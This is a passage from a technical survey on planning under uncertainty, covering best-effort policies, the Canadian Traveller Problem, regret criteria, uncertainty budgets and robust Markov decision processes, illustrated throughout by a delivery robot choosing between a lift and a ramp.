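- **Never give up.** If nothing guarantees the goal, still try to achieve it when circumstances allow.
- **Cooperate.** Where possible, help the environment to fulfil the assumptions.

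The paper's example of laziness is a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When the 101st plane arrives, the assumption is false, and a controller that meets only the first demand may stop serving all of them. A better controller would respond a little more slowly or turn away the extra plane. Giving up is a different fault. The system might be unable to guarantee safe handling of 101 planes that all declare an emergency together, but it should still try to handle planes safely, because such an event is unlikely.

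The paper compares the demands by scoring the four possible outcomes. Only the order of the scores within each column matters:

| Outcome | Be correct | Don't be lazy | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption holds, goal achieved | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Assumption fails, goal achieved | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Assumption fails, goal missed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Assumption holds, goal missed | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

A robot that jams the lift and never delivers the parcel gets full marks under the first scheme, but this is the worst outcome under the third.

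The paper reviews eleven approaches and finds that none meets all four demands, though best-effort policies are correct and never give up. Defining an assumption as a set of environment strategies, as Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin do, adds some protection against sabotage. For strong policies, this definition gives the same result as writing the assumption into the goal as an "if", as long as the environment can always uphold the assumption. For best-effort policies, the two methods can give very different results.

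In their example, the captors of the *Star Wars* droid C-3PO make it load boxes onto a ship. They will dismantle it if it stops while boxes are waiting, or if the ship has to leave before the loading is finished. The droid's goal is to survive until its friends rescue it. Assuming the captors follow these rules, the droid's best effort is to keep loading.

If the captors' rules are written into the goal, so that it becomes "if the captors follow their rules, the droid survives", then doing nothing becomes an undominated choice. This is because in one imaginary environment, the captors break their rules by sparing an idle droid but dismantle a working one when the ship leaves early. Against those captors, idleness satisfies the conditional goal and work does not. However, captors who follow their rules are certain to dismantle an idle droid.

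Either definition still permits laziness. After an unmodelled failure, the history no longer matches any environment strategy in Ω, so anything the robot does from then on counts as best effort, unless the designer adds a weaker assumption with its own goal.

*Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) extends best effort to several agents that share an environment, such as two robots that need the same lift. It compares one agent's policies against everything its peers might do, and also compares sets with one policy per agent.

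### When best-effort policies tie

With a 12-minute deadline, the ramp is the only best-effort choice as long as the ramp cannot fail. Suppose the designer now adds to the model a possible blockage near the top of the ramp, which the robot would discover after 9 minutes, with no time to go back. The ramp policy succeeds if the ramp is clear, and the lift-first policy succeeds if the lift works. Each succeeds in a case where the other fails, so neither dominates and both are best-effort. This holds even if the ramp is blocked once in ten years and the lift breaks down every other day.

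Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin acknowledge that dominance cannot rank such policies without information about which environment strategies matter more, but point out that an assumption can supply that information. If the designer rules out a blocked ramp, the ramp policy is again the only best-effort one. This is a crude way to express a probability, though, since each failure either counts in full or doesn't count.

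*Good-Enough Synthesis* (Almagor and Kupferman, 2020) sets a more demanding standard, which can reveal whether such a tie exists. The environment produces a sequence of inputs, and the agent produces a sequence of outputs. An input sequence is hopeful if at least one output sequence, paired with it, would satisfy the specification. A good-enough system must satisfy the specification on every hopeful input sequence, even though it has to choose each output before seeing later inputs.

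Under the 9-minute deadline, the hopeful inputs are those in which the lift works. The lift-first policy succeeds on all of them, so it is good enough. Under the 12-minute deadline with a ramp that may be blocked, two of the hopeful inputs conflict:

- The lift works and the ramp is blocked.
- The lift is broken and the ramp is clear.

The robot must commit before it knows which of these it faces, so no policy succeeds on both. There are two best-effort policies but no good-enough policy.

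Knowing whether a good-enough policy exists is useful to a designer either way. Such a policy succeeds on every input sequence on which any policy could, so no other policy has a better chance of success, however likely each input is. If there is no such policy, the best choice can depend on how likely the inputs are, and the designer needs to know those probabilities. However, the standard suits a lift better than a person at a workbench, because it compares policies against the same inputs, and a person might have moved different blocks if the robot had acted differently.

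Deciding whether a good-enough system exists takes double-exponential time if the specification is in temporal logic, again because of the step that builds the automaton. *The 2-Token Theorem* (2025) covers specifications that are already deterministic parity automata, which accept or reject infinite runs based on numbers called priorities. The decision then takes polynomial time for any fixed number of priorities.

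When probabilities are available, a planner can instead maximise the chance of success. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* warns that a policy optimal against a random environment may fail against a hostile one, even where a strong policy exists. It suggests using probabilities to choose between actions in states that offer no guarantee, or between several strong policies. For the 12-minute robot, this would break the tie in favour of the ramp.

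### Guaranteeing some of several goals

Many specifications are lists of goals, and a planner that must satisfy all of them returns no plan if two conflict. Two papers from 2026 study how to find the combinations of goals that the agent can still guarantee.

With n goals there are 2ⁿ combinations, so testing them one by one soon becomes slow. *Multi-Property Synthesis* (Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2026) handles all the combinations in one backward search. Each goal i has a switch kᵢ, which is on if the goal is required. The search starts from every pair of a state and a switch setting in which all the required goals hold, then works backwards as it would for a single goal.

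The result is a formula for each state that describes every combination of goals the agent can guarantee from there. In one example the formula is "not k₁ or not k₃", so the agent can guarantee any combination that leaves out goal 1 or goal 3. The formulas can stay short because an agent that can guarantee a set of goals can also guarantee any subset of it.

The new method is reported to be up to a hundred times faster than testing combinations separately. In the representative results, the speedups of that size come from tasks that both methods solved in under 0.02 seconds. On the larger tasks, the new method was between about 1.6 and 13 times faster. The largest robot navigation task, with 17 goals and about 100 million states, took 17 minutes instead of 47.

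Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, also take into account what the agent observes along the way. Their example is a robot that should visit as many of five rooms as possible. One path leads to Room 1 for certain. The other leads to a switch that the environment controls, which sends the robot either to Rooms 2 and 3 or to Rooms 4 and 5. If each goal has a weight, there are two natural ways to score a policy:

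- **Max-guarantee** adds up the weights of the goals that the policy achieves on every run.
- **Max-observation** adds up the weights achieved on each run and takes the lowest total.

With all weights set to 1, the path to Room 1 scores 1 on both measures. The path to the switch scores 0 on max-guarantee, because no particular room is guaranteed, but 2 on max-observation. The appropriate measure depends on whether somebody needs to know in advance which goals the robot will achieve.

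A third version, incremental max-observation, recalculates the best guarantee after every history. Suppose the robot has reached Room 2 and can either go on to Room 3 or go down to Rooms 4 and 5, which would give three rooms in all. Ordinary max-observation is indifferent between the two options, because the other switch setting limits the worst-case total to two either way. The incremental version chooses Rooms 4 and 5. Weinhuber and colleagues leave such adaptation to future work, along with weights and probabilities.

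Cao and colleagues tested their methods on 1,145 specifications in which no policy could guarantee all the goals. With a limit of 5 minutes, each method solved between 1,005 and 1,060 of them. The incremental version took little extra time. Max-observation achieved a higher guaranteed total than max-guarantee on only 16 specifications, so committing to particular goals in advance rarely lowered the guaranteed total on these benchmarks.

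These methods complement best-effort policies. If the robot's only goal is delivery within 9 minutes, its lowest total is 0 whether it takes the ramp or tries the lift first. All three versions therefore rank the two policies equally, even though trying the lift first strictly dominates taking the ramp.

### Harmless and disastrous failures

A yes-or-no goal does not distinguish between ways of failing. Suppose the lift may also stop between floors and trap the parcel until an engineer comes the next day. Under the 9-minute deadline, the best-effort policy is still to try the lift, because only the lift can succeed. Taking the ramp would make the robot just one minute late, but under this goal that is the same failure as losing a day.

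The weights of Cao and colleagues partly solve this problem. The designer can keep the first goal and add a second, that the parcel arrives the same day. The ramp guarantees the second goal and the lift guarantees neither, so both max-guarantee and max-observation now select the ramp.

If the lift may already be broken when the robot arrives but never traps the parcel, both routes guarantee same-day delivery and their scores are equal. A designer could then break the tie by using best effort on the 9-minute goal. The robot would try the lift first, and if the lift was broken, the incremental version would send the robot to the ramp. If the 9-minute goal were the only goal, the robot could stay at the broken lift all day. All of this depends on the designer listing the goals that separate a bad failure from a mild one.

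Another option is to replace the yes-or-no goal with a quantity to minimize, such as time taken. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (2024) studies undominated policies for goals of this kind and finds that these policies can be too optimistic. It proposes policies that are undominated and also keep the guarantee of reaching the goal, and shows that they are no harder to compute than undominated policies in general.

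With 15 minutes available, the delivery robot is guaranteed to deliver whether it takes the ramp or tries the lift first. The ramp always takes 10 minutes, while trying the lift first takes 4 minutes if the lift works and 14 if it doesn't. Neither option is quicker in both cases, so neither dominates the other. The choice depends on how often the lift works and how much the robot's owner minds a slow delivery.

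## Deciding how much caution is worth its cost

Without a deadline, only the delivery time matters. There are several reasonable ways to compare the two routes, and they disagree:

| Criterion | Ramp | Lift first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case time | 10 minutes | 14 minutes | Ramp |
| Worst-case regret | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | Lift first |
| Worst ratio to the best possible time | 2.5 | 1.4 | Lift first |
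| Expected time, if the lift is broken with probability p | 10 minutes | 4 + 10p minutes | Lift first if p is below 0.6 |

Regret is the time the robot loses compared with the best it could have done if it had known whether the lift worked. It loses 6 minutes if it takes the ramp while the lift works, and 4 minutes if it tries a broken lift. The ratio divides the same pairs of times instead of subtracting them, which gives 10/4 for the ramp and 14/10 for the lift.

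### What speaks for each criterion

Worst-case time is the right measure if a slow delivery does serious harm and a quick one brings little benefit. It needs no probabilities and is often easy to compute. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, point out that a convex problem, the kind that standard methods solve efficiently, usually remains convex when the planner minimises the worst case. The drawback is that this measure ignores every outcome except the worst. If the ramp took an hour, the worst-case times would be 60 minutes for the ramp and 64 for the lift. The robot would still take the ramp, even though the lift could be 56 minutes faster and would be at most 4 minutes slower.

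The criterion also can't distinguish between policies if the worst scenario is equally bad under all of them. Suppose the building is sometimes locked, so that the parcel arrives the next morning whatever the robot does. The ramp and the lift then have the same worst case. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) explains that regret avoids this problem because every policy has zero regret in a scenario where no policy could have done better. Adding the locked building therefore leaves the comparison at 6 minutes against 4.

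The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimising the worst regret in 1951, in response to the caution of the worst-case approach. Minimising regret suits a robot that has no reliable probabilities but can tolerate an occasional slow trip. Liang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Regret Task Allocation and Planning of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot System*, used it for teams of robots that collect resources in partly known places. Each resource is certain to be in one region and may also be in others, much as the robot can count on the ramp but not the lift. Probabilities are often unavailable on a first visit, and a planner that minimises the worst-case cost undervalues exploration.

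However, Kurtz and van Parys show that a decision with the lowest worst regret can give less protection against a bad outcome than trusting the prediction. Adding an option that nobody takes can also change which decision has the lowest worst regret. Suppose a porter offers to carry the parcel up, but only if the robot accepts before setting off. The porter needs 7 minutes if the lift is broken and 11 if it works, because the porter has other jobs to do first when the lift is working. The best possible time with a broken lift is now 7 minutes, which raises the worst regret of trying the lift from 4 to 7. The porter's worst regret is also 7 and the ramp's is still 6, so the robot now chooses the ramp over the lift, although neither route has changed.

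The ratio is convenient for comparing trips of different lengths, since losing 4 minutes matters more on a short trip than on a long one. It usually favors the same option as regret, but not always. If the ramp took 7 minutes, it would have a lower worst regret than the lift (3 minutes against 4) but a higher worst ratio (1.75 against 1.57).

For a robot that makes the same trip every day, expected time is a good criterion. If the lift is broken one day in ten, trying it first takes 5 minutes on average, so 100 deliveries take about 500 minutes instead of 1,000. The designer only needs to know whether the probability that the lift is broken is above or below 0.6. Minimizing average regret leads to the same choice because, as *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future* (2025) notes, average regret and average time differ by the average of the best possible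 times, which is the same for every policy. An average doesn't show the spread, though, and for a single urgent delivery the 14 minutes it takes when the lift is broken may matter more than the 5-minute average.

### The Canadian Traveller Problem

The choice between the lift and the ramp is a small case of the much-studied Canadian Traveller Problem, which Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced in 1991. A traveller has a complete map, but snow has blocked some of the roads, and the traveller learns that a road is blocked only on reaching one end of it. In one version, at most k roads are blocked and at least one route stays open. The ratio criterion for a strategy here is its competitive ratio, which is the distance travelled divided by the length of the shortest open route, in the worst case.

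Bampis, Escoffier and Xefteris (2022), in *Canadian Traveller Problem with Predictions*, describe a simple strategy by Westphal called Backtrack. The traveller takes the shortest route that might be open. On meeting a block, the traveller returns to the start and takes the shortest remaining route. Since shorter routes come first, each failed attempt costs at most twice the length of the shortest open route. There are at most k failures, so the competitive ratio is at most

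2k + 1.

When up to k routes may be blocked, no deterministic strategy can guarantee a journey less than 2k + 1 times as long as the shortest open route. For example, a traveller may have k + 1 separate routes, each 1 kilometre long, with any block just before the end. Whatever order the traveller chooses, the first k routes may be the blocked ones. The traveller then covers 2k kilometres on failed attempts and 1 on the last, when 1 would have been enough.

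With one possible block, the bound is 3. The robot's ratio is much lower, at 1.4, because it discovers a broken lift after 2 minutes and so loses only 4 minutes on top of the 10 it needs for the ramp.

A traveller who chooses at random can do better on average if the blocks don't depend on the choice. In the example with equal routes, trying them in random order makes the open route equally likely to come at any position, so the average distance is k + 1 kilometres. Westphal proved that no randomised strategy can guarantee a lower ratio. Likewise, if the robot tries the lift with probability 0.6 and otherwise takes the ramp, its expected regret is 2.4 minutes whether or not the lift works. If it always tries the lift, its regret can reach 4 minutes.

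### Replanning from the current position

After a failure, many robots compute the shortest route from wherever they are instead of returning to the start. On general maps, the ratio of this greedy strategy can grow exponentially with k.

The worst case can still be bad on a grid of city streets. *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids* (Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko, 2026) describes a square grid where the destination is three steps away, behind a wall of blocked streets. At each crossing, the shortest route appears to go around the wall by the next street, so the traveller keeps going in the same direction. With 100 blocked streets, the traveller takes 201 steps, although a route in the other direction takes 5.

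Their own strategy limits how far the traveller goes before reconsidering. The traveller draws a square around the start and explores the edges of any group of blocks inside it. If there is no way through, the traveller returns to the start, doubles the size of the square and tries again. On grids with equal street lengths and no large holes, this keeps the ratio within a constant multiple of √k, and no deterministic strategy can improve on that rate of growth. If street lengths vary or the grid has large holes, the best possible ratio again grows in proportion to k.

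Other maps allow better guarantees. *The Canadian Traveller Problem on outerplanar graphs* (2024) gives a strategy with a ratio of 9, however many roads are blocked. The ratio holds when all roads are the same length and the map can be drawn with no roads crossing and every junction on the outer edge.

A designer with a particular map could instead compute the plan with the shortest worst-case journey. *Canadian Traveller Problems in Temporal Graphs* (Bellitto, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a game between a traveller and an opponent who places the blocks. It proves that the problem is NP-hard even with four blocks, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Part of the difficulty is that the traveller has to remember which roads were open. In an example with two blocks, the traveller finds the road ahead blocked and can either go on by another road or turn back. If a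 certain road at the start was also blocked, the traveller has found both blocks and can safely go on. If that road was open, the traveller should go back and use it.

The difficulty disappears if the roads are one-way and never lead back to an earlier junction. A planner can then work backwards from the destination, calculating the worst remaining distance from each junction for each number of blocks still to come, from 0 to k. The running time is proportional to k² times the size of the map.

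All these results assume that a blocked road stays blocked. *OSCAR* (2026) studies robots whose obstacles may move away, so the robot also has to decide how long to wait before taking another route. How long to wait may be the more useful question for a robot at a busy lift.

### Using a prediction that may be wrong

A traveller often has some idea of which roads are blocked, perhaps from a navigation app. Following the app blindly works very well when it is right but may work very badly when it is wrong, while ignoring it guarantees no better than a competitive ratio of 2k + 1. Bampis and colleagues worked out the exact tradeoff for strategies between these two extremes.

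They assume a prediction for every road, with at most k roads predicted to be blocked. The designer chooses a number e, between 0 and 2k, and requires the traveller to cover less than 1 + e times the shortest possible distance whenever the prediction is right. A small e means more trust in the prediction. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the shortest route that avoids every road predicted to be blocked, and call its length c.
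2. Ignore the prediction at first and try the shortest routes, as in Backtrack. Stop before the round trips would add up to e × c or more.
3. Try the predicted route.
4. If it turns out to be blocked, return to the start and continue with Backtrack.

If the prediction is right, c is the shortest possible distance and the traveller has wasted less than e × c on other routes. If the prediction is wrong, the ratio is at most

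2k − 1 + 4k/e.

To see why, let L be the length of the shortest open route. In the worst case, the traveller tries k routes besides the predicted one, and only the last succeeds. These trips add up to at most (2k − 1)L. The failed trip along the predicted route adds 2c. The traveller took that route only because at most k round trips, each no longer than 2L, would have added up to at least e × c. So c is at most 2kL/e, and the failed trip adds at most 4kL/e.

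No deterministic algorithm can offer a better combination. The proof uses k routes of length 1 that are predicted to be blocked and one route of length 2k/e that is predicted to be open. If the prediction is right, a traveller who tries all the short routes first covers 2k + 2k/e, which is exactly 1 + e times the shortest possible distance and just over the limit. The traveller must therefore try the long route while at least one short route is still untested. In the worst case, the long route is blocked and only the last short route is open. The traveller then covers 2(k − 1) on the other short routes, 4k/e on the long one and 1 on the last. Since the shortest open route has length 1, this total is also the ratio, and it equals the bound above.

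With k = 1, the bound for a wrong prediction is 1 + 4/e:

| e | Bound if the prediction is right | Bound if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |

At e = 0.5, the proof's example has a short route of 1 kilometre and a long one of 4. Testing the short route first and finding it blocked would make the journey 6 kilometres when 4 was possible, a ratio of 1.5, so the traveller has to start with the long route. If the long route is blocked, the journey is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 kilometres instead of 1. At e = 2, the bounds for correct and wrong predictions are both 3, the same as without a prediction. Lowering the bound for a correct prediction from 3 to 1.5 therefore raises the bound for a wrong one from 3 to 9.

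The robot faces a much milder trade-off. Suppose the building's website reports that the lift is broken. If the report is right, trying the lift anyway takes 14 minutes instead of 10, a ratio of 1.4. A designer who accepts any ratio below 1.5 can let the robot check the lift despite the report. A designer who insists on a ratio below 1.2 must send it straight to the ramp. The ramp always works and takes only 2.5 times as long as the lift, so even if the report is wrong, the ratio is far below the theoretical worst case.

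Two errors can make a prediction useless for these guarantees. In the proof's example, the only errors are one route wrongly predicted to be open and one wrongly predicted to be blocked. Bampis and colleagues also show that if the prediction may contain two errors, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a ratio below 2k + 1, which the traveller could guarantee without the prediction. If it contains at most one error and k is known and at least 3, a ratio of 2k − 1 is possible. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) discusses similar brittleness in other problems, where an algorithm may have to accept a worse tradeoff between these two bounds if its performance is to decline gradually as the errors grow.

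Randomising again improves the tradeoff. With one possible block and separate routes, a randomised algorithm can keep the expected ratio to 1 + e when the prediction is right and 1 + 1/e when it is wrong, for e up to 1. At e = 0.5, the expected ratio when the prediction is wrong is 3, compared with 9 without randomisation.

### Budgets for uncertain quantities

Caution can also be a matter of degree. A lift either works or doesn't, but a door may delay the robot by anything from a few seconds to several minutes. If a plan depends on many uncertain quantities like this delay, assuming that they all take their worst values at once is usually far too pessimistic. Bertsimas and Sim (2004) proposed a budget, Γ, that limits how many can be at their worst values together. It resembles a fault budget, which limits the number of failures, but it doesn't have to be a whole number.

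Suppose a route takes 10 minutes without delays but passes through five automatic doors, which may hold the robot up for as much as 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 minutes. A second route has no doors and always takes 18 minutes. In general, if stage i normally takes aᵢ minutes and may take up to dᵢ more, the time to plan for is

sum of all aᵢ + sum of the Γ largest dᵢ.

| Γ | Time to plan for with doors | Better route |
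|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 minutes | Doors |
| 1 | 14 minutes | Doors |
| 2 | 17 minutes | Doors |
| 3 | 19 minutes | No doors |
| 5 | 22 minutes | No doors |

At Γ = 2.5, half of the third-largest delay counts, and the two routes tie at 18 minutes. To choose between them, the designer only has to judge whether three or more doors are likely to be at their slowest on the same trip, not pick an exact value of Γ.

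A modest budget can cover most of the risk when there are many quantities. Bertsimas and Sim proved that if n quantities vary independently and symmetrically around their normal values, a plan with a budget of Γ has at most an exp(−Γ²/2n) chance of exceeding its planned total. With 100 quantities and a budget of 30, the bound is about 1.1%. The guarantee depends on independence, so it would not hold for doors that all slow down whenever the building is crowded.

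### Putting a price on assumptions

Another way to control caution is to charge the planner for every assumption it makes. Keren, Bernardini and colleagues, in *Reasoning About Plan Robustness Versus Plan Cost for Partially Informed Agents*, study agents that fill gaps in their knowledge with convenient assumptions and replan when one proves false. They give every physical action a cost of 1 and every assumption a cost C, which the designer chooses. The planner then minimises

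number of physical actions + C × number of assumptions.

In one example, a robot crosses a grid in which six cells may or may not be free. The shortest plan takes 4 moves but requires three of those cells to be free, so it works in 8 of the 64 possible combinations of free and blocked cells. The most cautious plan takes 10 moves and works in all 64. If each cell assumed to be free adds a penalty of C to the number of moves, the totals are 4 + 3C and 10, so the cautious plan has the lower total when C is above 2. Other plans lie between the two.

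For the delivery robot, the trip takes 4 minutes by lift if the lift works and 10 minutes by ramp. If we add a penalty to the lift time for assuming that the lift works, the robot should try the lift when the penalty is below 6 minutes. A sensible penalty is the probability p that the lift is broken, multiplied by the time lost if it is. A broken lift turns a 4-minute trip into a 14-minute one, so the penalty is 10p minutes and the robot should try the lift when p is below 0.6. Minimising expected time gives the same threshold.

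A plan that looks inefficient may turn out more efficient in use, because each wrong assumption wastes steps. Keren and colleagues tested this by sampling 100 possible worlds for each starting state of knowledge. When the task was to deliver balls of unknown colours, the plans that made the fewest assumptions had the lowest total cost, because the agent had to replan less often. On a grid with hidden pits and monsters, a more optimistic planner had the lowest total cost. It took the shortest plan available and compared assumptions only to break ties. Plans with no assumptions failed on most of these tasks. Finding the most robust plans also took up to about nine times as long as using the standard method.

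### What robustness costs when the model is incomplete

Sometimes the designer knows which parts of the model are doubtful. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) lets the designer list conditions and effects that an action might have, each with a probability. For example, a gripper with a suspected fault might be able to lift only light balls. With K of these possible conditions and effects, there are 2ᴷ possible complete models, and a plan's robustness is the total probability of the models in which it succeeds.

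Such a fault is permanent, so retrying does not help. The plan becomes more robust only if it includes a different way to reach the goal.

Such alternatives can be expensive. In one test, two satellites had to take images with instruments whose lenses might be defective. All lenses of the same material shared the same defect, so a more robust plan had to use instruments of different materials. With three materials, the planner produced these plans:

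| Required robustness | Actions in the plan |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 53 |

Raising the requirement from 0.5 to 0.6 added 16 actions and increased the planning time from about 25 seconds to 217. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 added no actions. The plan grows in jumps because it needs either a whole extra instrument or none, so a designer should look for where the jumps occur before setting the requirement.

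Some of the extra plan length comes from the planner, which ignored action costs. In a second test, robots from different manufacturers loaded containers, and each manufacturer's robots had a 70% chance of being unable to lift them. With five manufacturers available, raising the required robustness from 0.3 to 0.4 lengthened the plan from 48 actions to 66. The longer plan used robots from all five, although two would have given a robustness of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. When the model contained only two manufacturers, the same increase added 6 actions instead of 18.

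These robustness figures are only as accurate as the designer's probabilities. If the designer gives none, each doubt gets a default probability of one half. In a small example with three doubts, a two-step plan succeeds in six of the eight possible models, so its robustness is 0.75. When the designer raises the probability of one possible condition from 0.5 to 0.9, the same plan's robustness falls to 0.55.

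## Planning when the chance of failure is itself uncertain

If the probability p that the lift is broken is below 0.6, trying the lift first takes less time on average than the ramp. To use this rule, the designer has to know whether p is below 0.6. Suppose the designer can tell from the building's records only that p is between 0.2 and 0.7. Trying the lift first then takes between 6 and 11 minutes on average, and the ramp takes 10, so the designer can't use the rule to choose between them.

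### Markov decision processes

The standard model for planning with known probabilities is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

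The value of a state, V(s), is the largest expected total reward the agent can collect from there. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) ].

In words, the best action is the one with the largest sum of immediate reward and expected value afterwards.

For the delivery robot, the designer can minimise minutes instead of maximising discounted rewards. The value of the starting state is then the smaller of 10 minutes, for taking the ramp, and 4 + 10p minutes, for trying the lift first.

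### Planning for a range of probabilities

A robust MDP replaces each exact probability with an uncertainty set, the range of probabilities that the planner treats as possible. The planner then looks for the policy with the best expected result under the worst probabilities in the set. In the simplest case, each state and action has its own set U(s, a), and the Bellman equation gains an inner minimum:

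V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) ].

*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes the inner minimum as a local optimisation problem, which the planner can solve separately for each state and action. To solve the whole equation, the planner starts with any guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce that error to less than a hundredth of its original size.

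For the lift, the worst probability in the range is 0.7:

| Chance that the lift is broken | Lift first | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 0.45 | 8.5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 0.6 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 0.7 | 11 minutes | 10 minutes |

A robust planner therefore takes the ramp, even though the lift is faster on average over four fifths of the range.

A robust planner is less cautious than one that plans for the worst outcome. The worst-outcome planner assumes the lift is broken and compares 14 minutes with 10, whatever the probabilities. The robust planner still averages over the lift working and being broken, but uses the least favourable probabilities in the range. If the probability of a broken lift ranged from 0.2 to 0.5, the worst expected time would be 9 minutes, and the robust planner would try the lift.

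A designer might prefer to average over the range as well. If every value from 0.2 to 0.7 is equally likely, the average is 0.45 and the lift is the better choice. For a single trip, only this average affects the choice. The robust approach is for designers who have no good reason to choose one average over another.

The range often comes from data. In applications, the uncertainty set usually contains all probabilities within some distance of an estimate (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). If the lift was broken on 9 of 20 recorded trips, the estimate of p is 0.45, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.67. The worst expected time is then 10.7 minutes, so the ramp is the better choice. If the lift was broken on 45 of 100 trips, the estimate is the same, but the interval shrinks to about 0.35 to 0.55. The worst expected time falls to 9.5 minutes, and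 the lift becomes the better choice.

A planner can use data to build an uncertainty set that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true probabilities. The robust policy's expected performance then has at least a 95% chance of matching or exceeding the worst-case value the planner calculated.

### Independence between states

The robust Bellman equation works because the choice of worst-case probabilities in one state does not restrict the choice in another. This condition is called rectangularity because the set of all combinations is a product of separate ranges, just as a rectangle is a product of two intervals.

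In the equation above, the ranges are also independent between actions. A weaker version, s-rectangularity, requires independence only between states, and the best policy may then have to choose actions at random. Suppose exactly one of a building's two lifts has power, and a robot delivering a parcel has time to try only one. If it always chooses the same lift, its worst-case chance of success is 0, but if it tosses a coin, its chance is one half whichever lift has power. This assumes that which lift has power may depend on the robot's policy but not on how the coin lands.

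Without independence between states, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément's proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every junction exactly once. An agent with no choices moves around the network and earns 1 each time it is at the first junction. An adversary tries to keep the agent's reward low by setting the transition probabilities, which must add up to 1 into each junction as well as out of it. With n junctions, this rule keeps the average gap between visits to the first junction at n steps or fewer. The reward can fall to its theoretical minimum only if every gap is exactly n steps, which requires a round trip that visits every junction exactly once.

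Assuming independence makes the problem solvable, but it can make the planner too pessimistic. Suppose the robot delivers one parcel in each of two identical buildings, and one engineer looks after both lifts. More attention to one lift means less for the other, so the two chances of a breakdown always add to 0.9, with each between 0.2 and 0.7. Trying the lift first in both buildings takes 17 minutes on average, however the engineer divides the work, while the two ramps take 20. A planner that treats the lifts as independent assumes a chance of 0.7 for both, so it calculates 22 minutes for the lifts and sends the robot up the ramps.

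The assumption makes no difference if the same value is the worst one everywhere. If both lifts had the same unknown chance of a breakdown, 0.7 would be the worst value for each, whether or not the planner treated them as independent.

*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) calls rectangular sets "quite conservative" and proposes a model in which all the probabilities depend on a few shared factors, such as the engineer's time, but these factors must vary independently of one another. In *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) found that existing models of this kind work with Bellman equations only if rewards don't depend on the next state. In that case, some rectangular set gives exactly the same worst-case values, so a planner that relies on Bellman equations can't get a less pessimistic answer by using one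 of these models instead of that set.

Another remedy is to limit how often the probabilities can be bad. Grand-Clément describes a model called "lightning does not strike twice", in which the probabilities can depart from their normal values at most k times. Suppose the lift is broken with probability 0.2 on a normal day and 0.7 on at most two of the next ten days. Trying the lift first every day takes at most 8 × 6 + 2 × 11 = 70 minutes on average, compared with 100 for the ramp. If every day could be a bad one, that maximum would be 110 minutes, and the ramp would be the better choice for the worst case.

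To solve this model, the planner adds the number of departures so far to the state, just as it counts failures for a fault budget. The count can affect the best action. On the last day, the robot should try the lift if both bad days have passed, because the trip then takes 6 minutes on average. If the last day could still be bad, it should take the ramp. Grand-Clément points out that an agent may be unable to know the count. The robot can see that the lift is broken, but not whether the chance of that was 0.2 or 0.7.

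### Choosing between policies with the same worst case

Policies with the same worst-case value can perform very differently in ordinary conditions. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) choose between such policies using dominance, which compares their expected rewards under each choice of probabilities in the uncertainty set. An optimal robust best-effort (ORBE) policy has the best possible worst-case value, and no other policy strictly dominates it.

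The paper's example has two states. In state 1 the agent earns nothing and chooses between two actions. Action a₁ leads to state 2 with probability ξ and action a₂ with probability 2ξ, where ξ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5. If the move fails, the agent stays in state 1. In state 2 it earns 1 per step and has an even chance of returning to state 1 after each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values from state 1 are:

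| ξ | Always a₁ | Always a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 6.2 |

To check the last row, let V₁ and V₂ be the values of states 1 and 2. Then V₂ = 1 + 0.45V₁ + 0.45V₂. When ξ = 0.5, action a₂ always succeeds, so V₁ = 0.9V₂, which gives V₁ ≈ 6.2. Action a₁ succeeds half the time, so V₁ = 0.45V₂ + 0.45V₁, which gives V₁ = 4.5.

In the worst case, ξ is 0 and the agent never leaves state 1, so every policy is worth 0. A robust planner has no reason to prefer a₂, although a₂ is better whenever ξ is above 0. Always choosing a₂ strictly dominates every other policy, including random mixtures, so it is the only ORBE policy. (The caption to the paper's plot names a₁ by mistake.)

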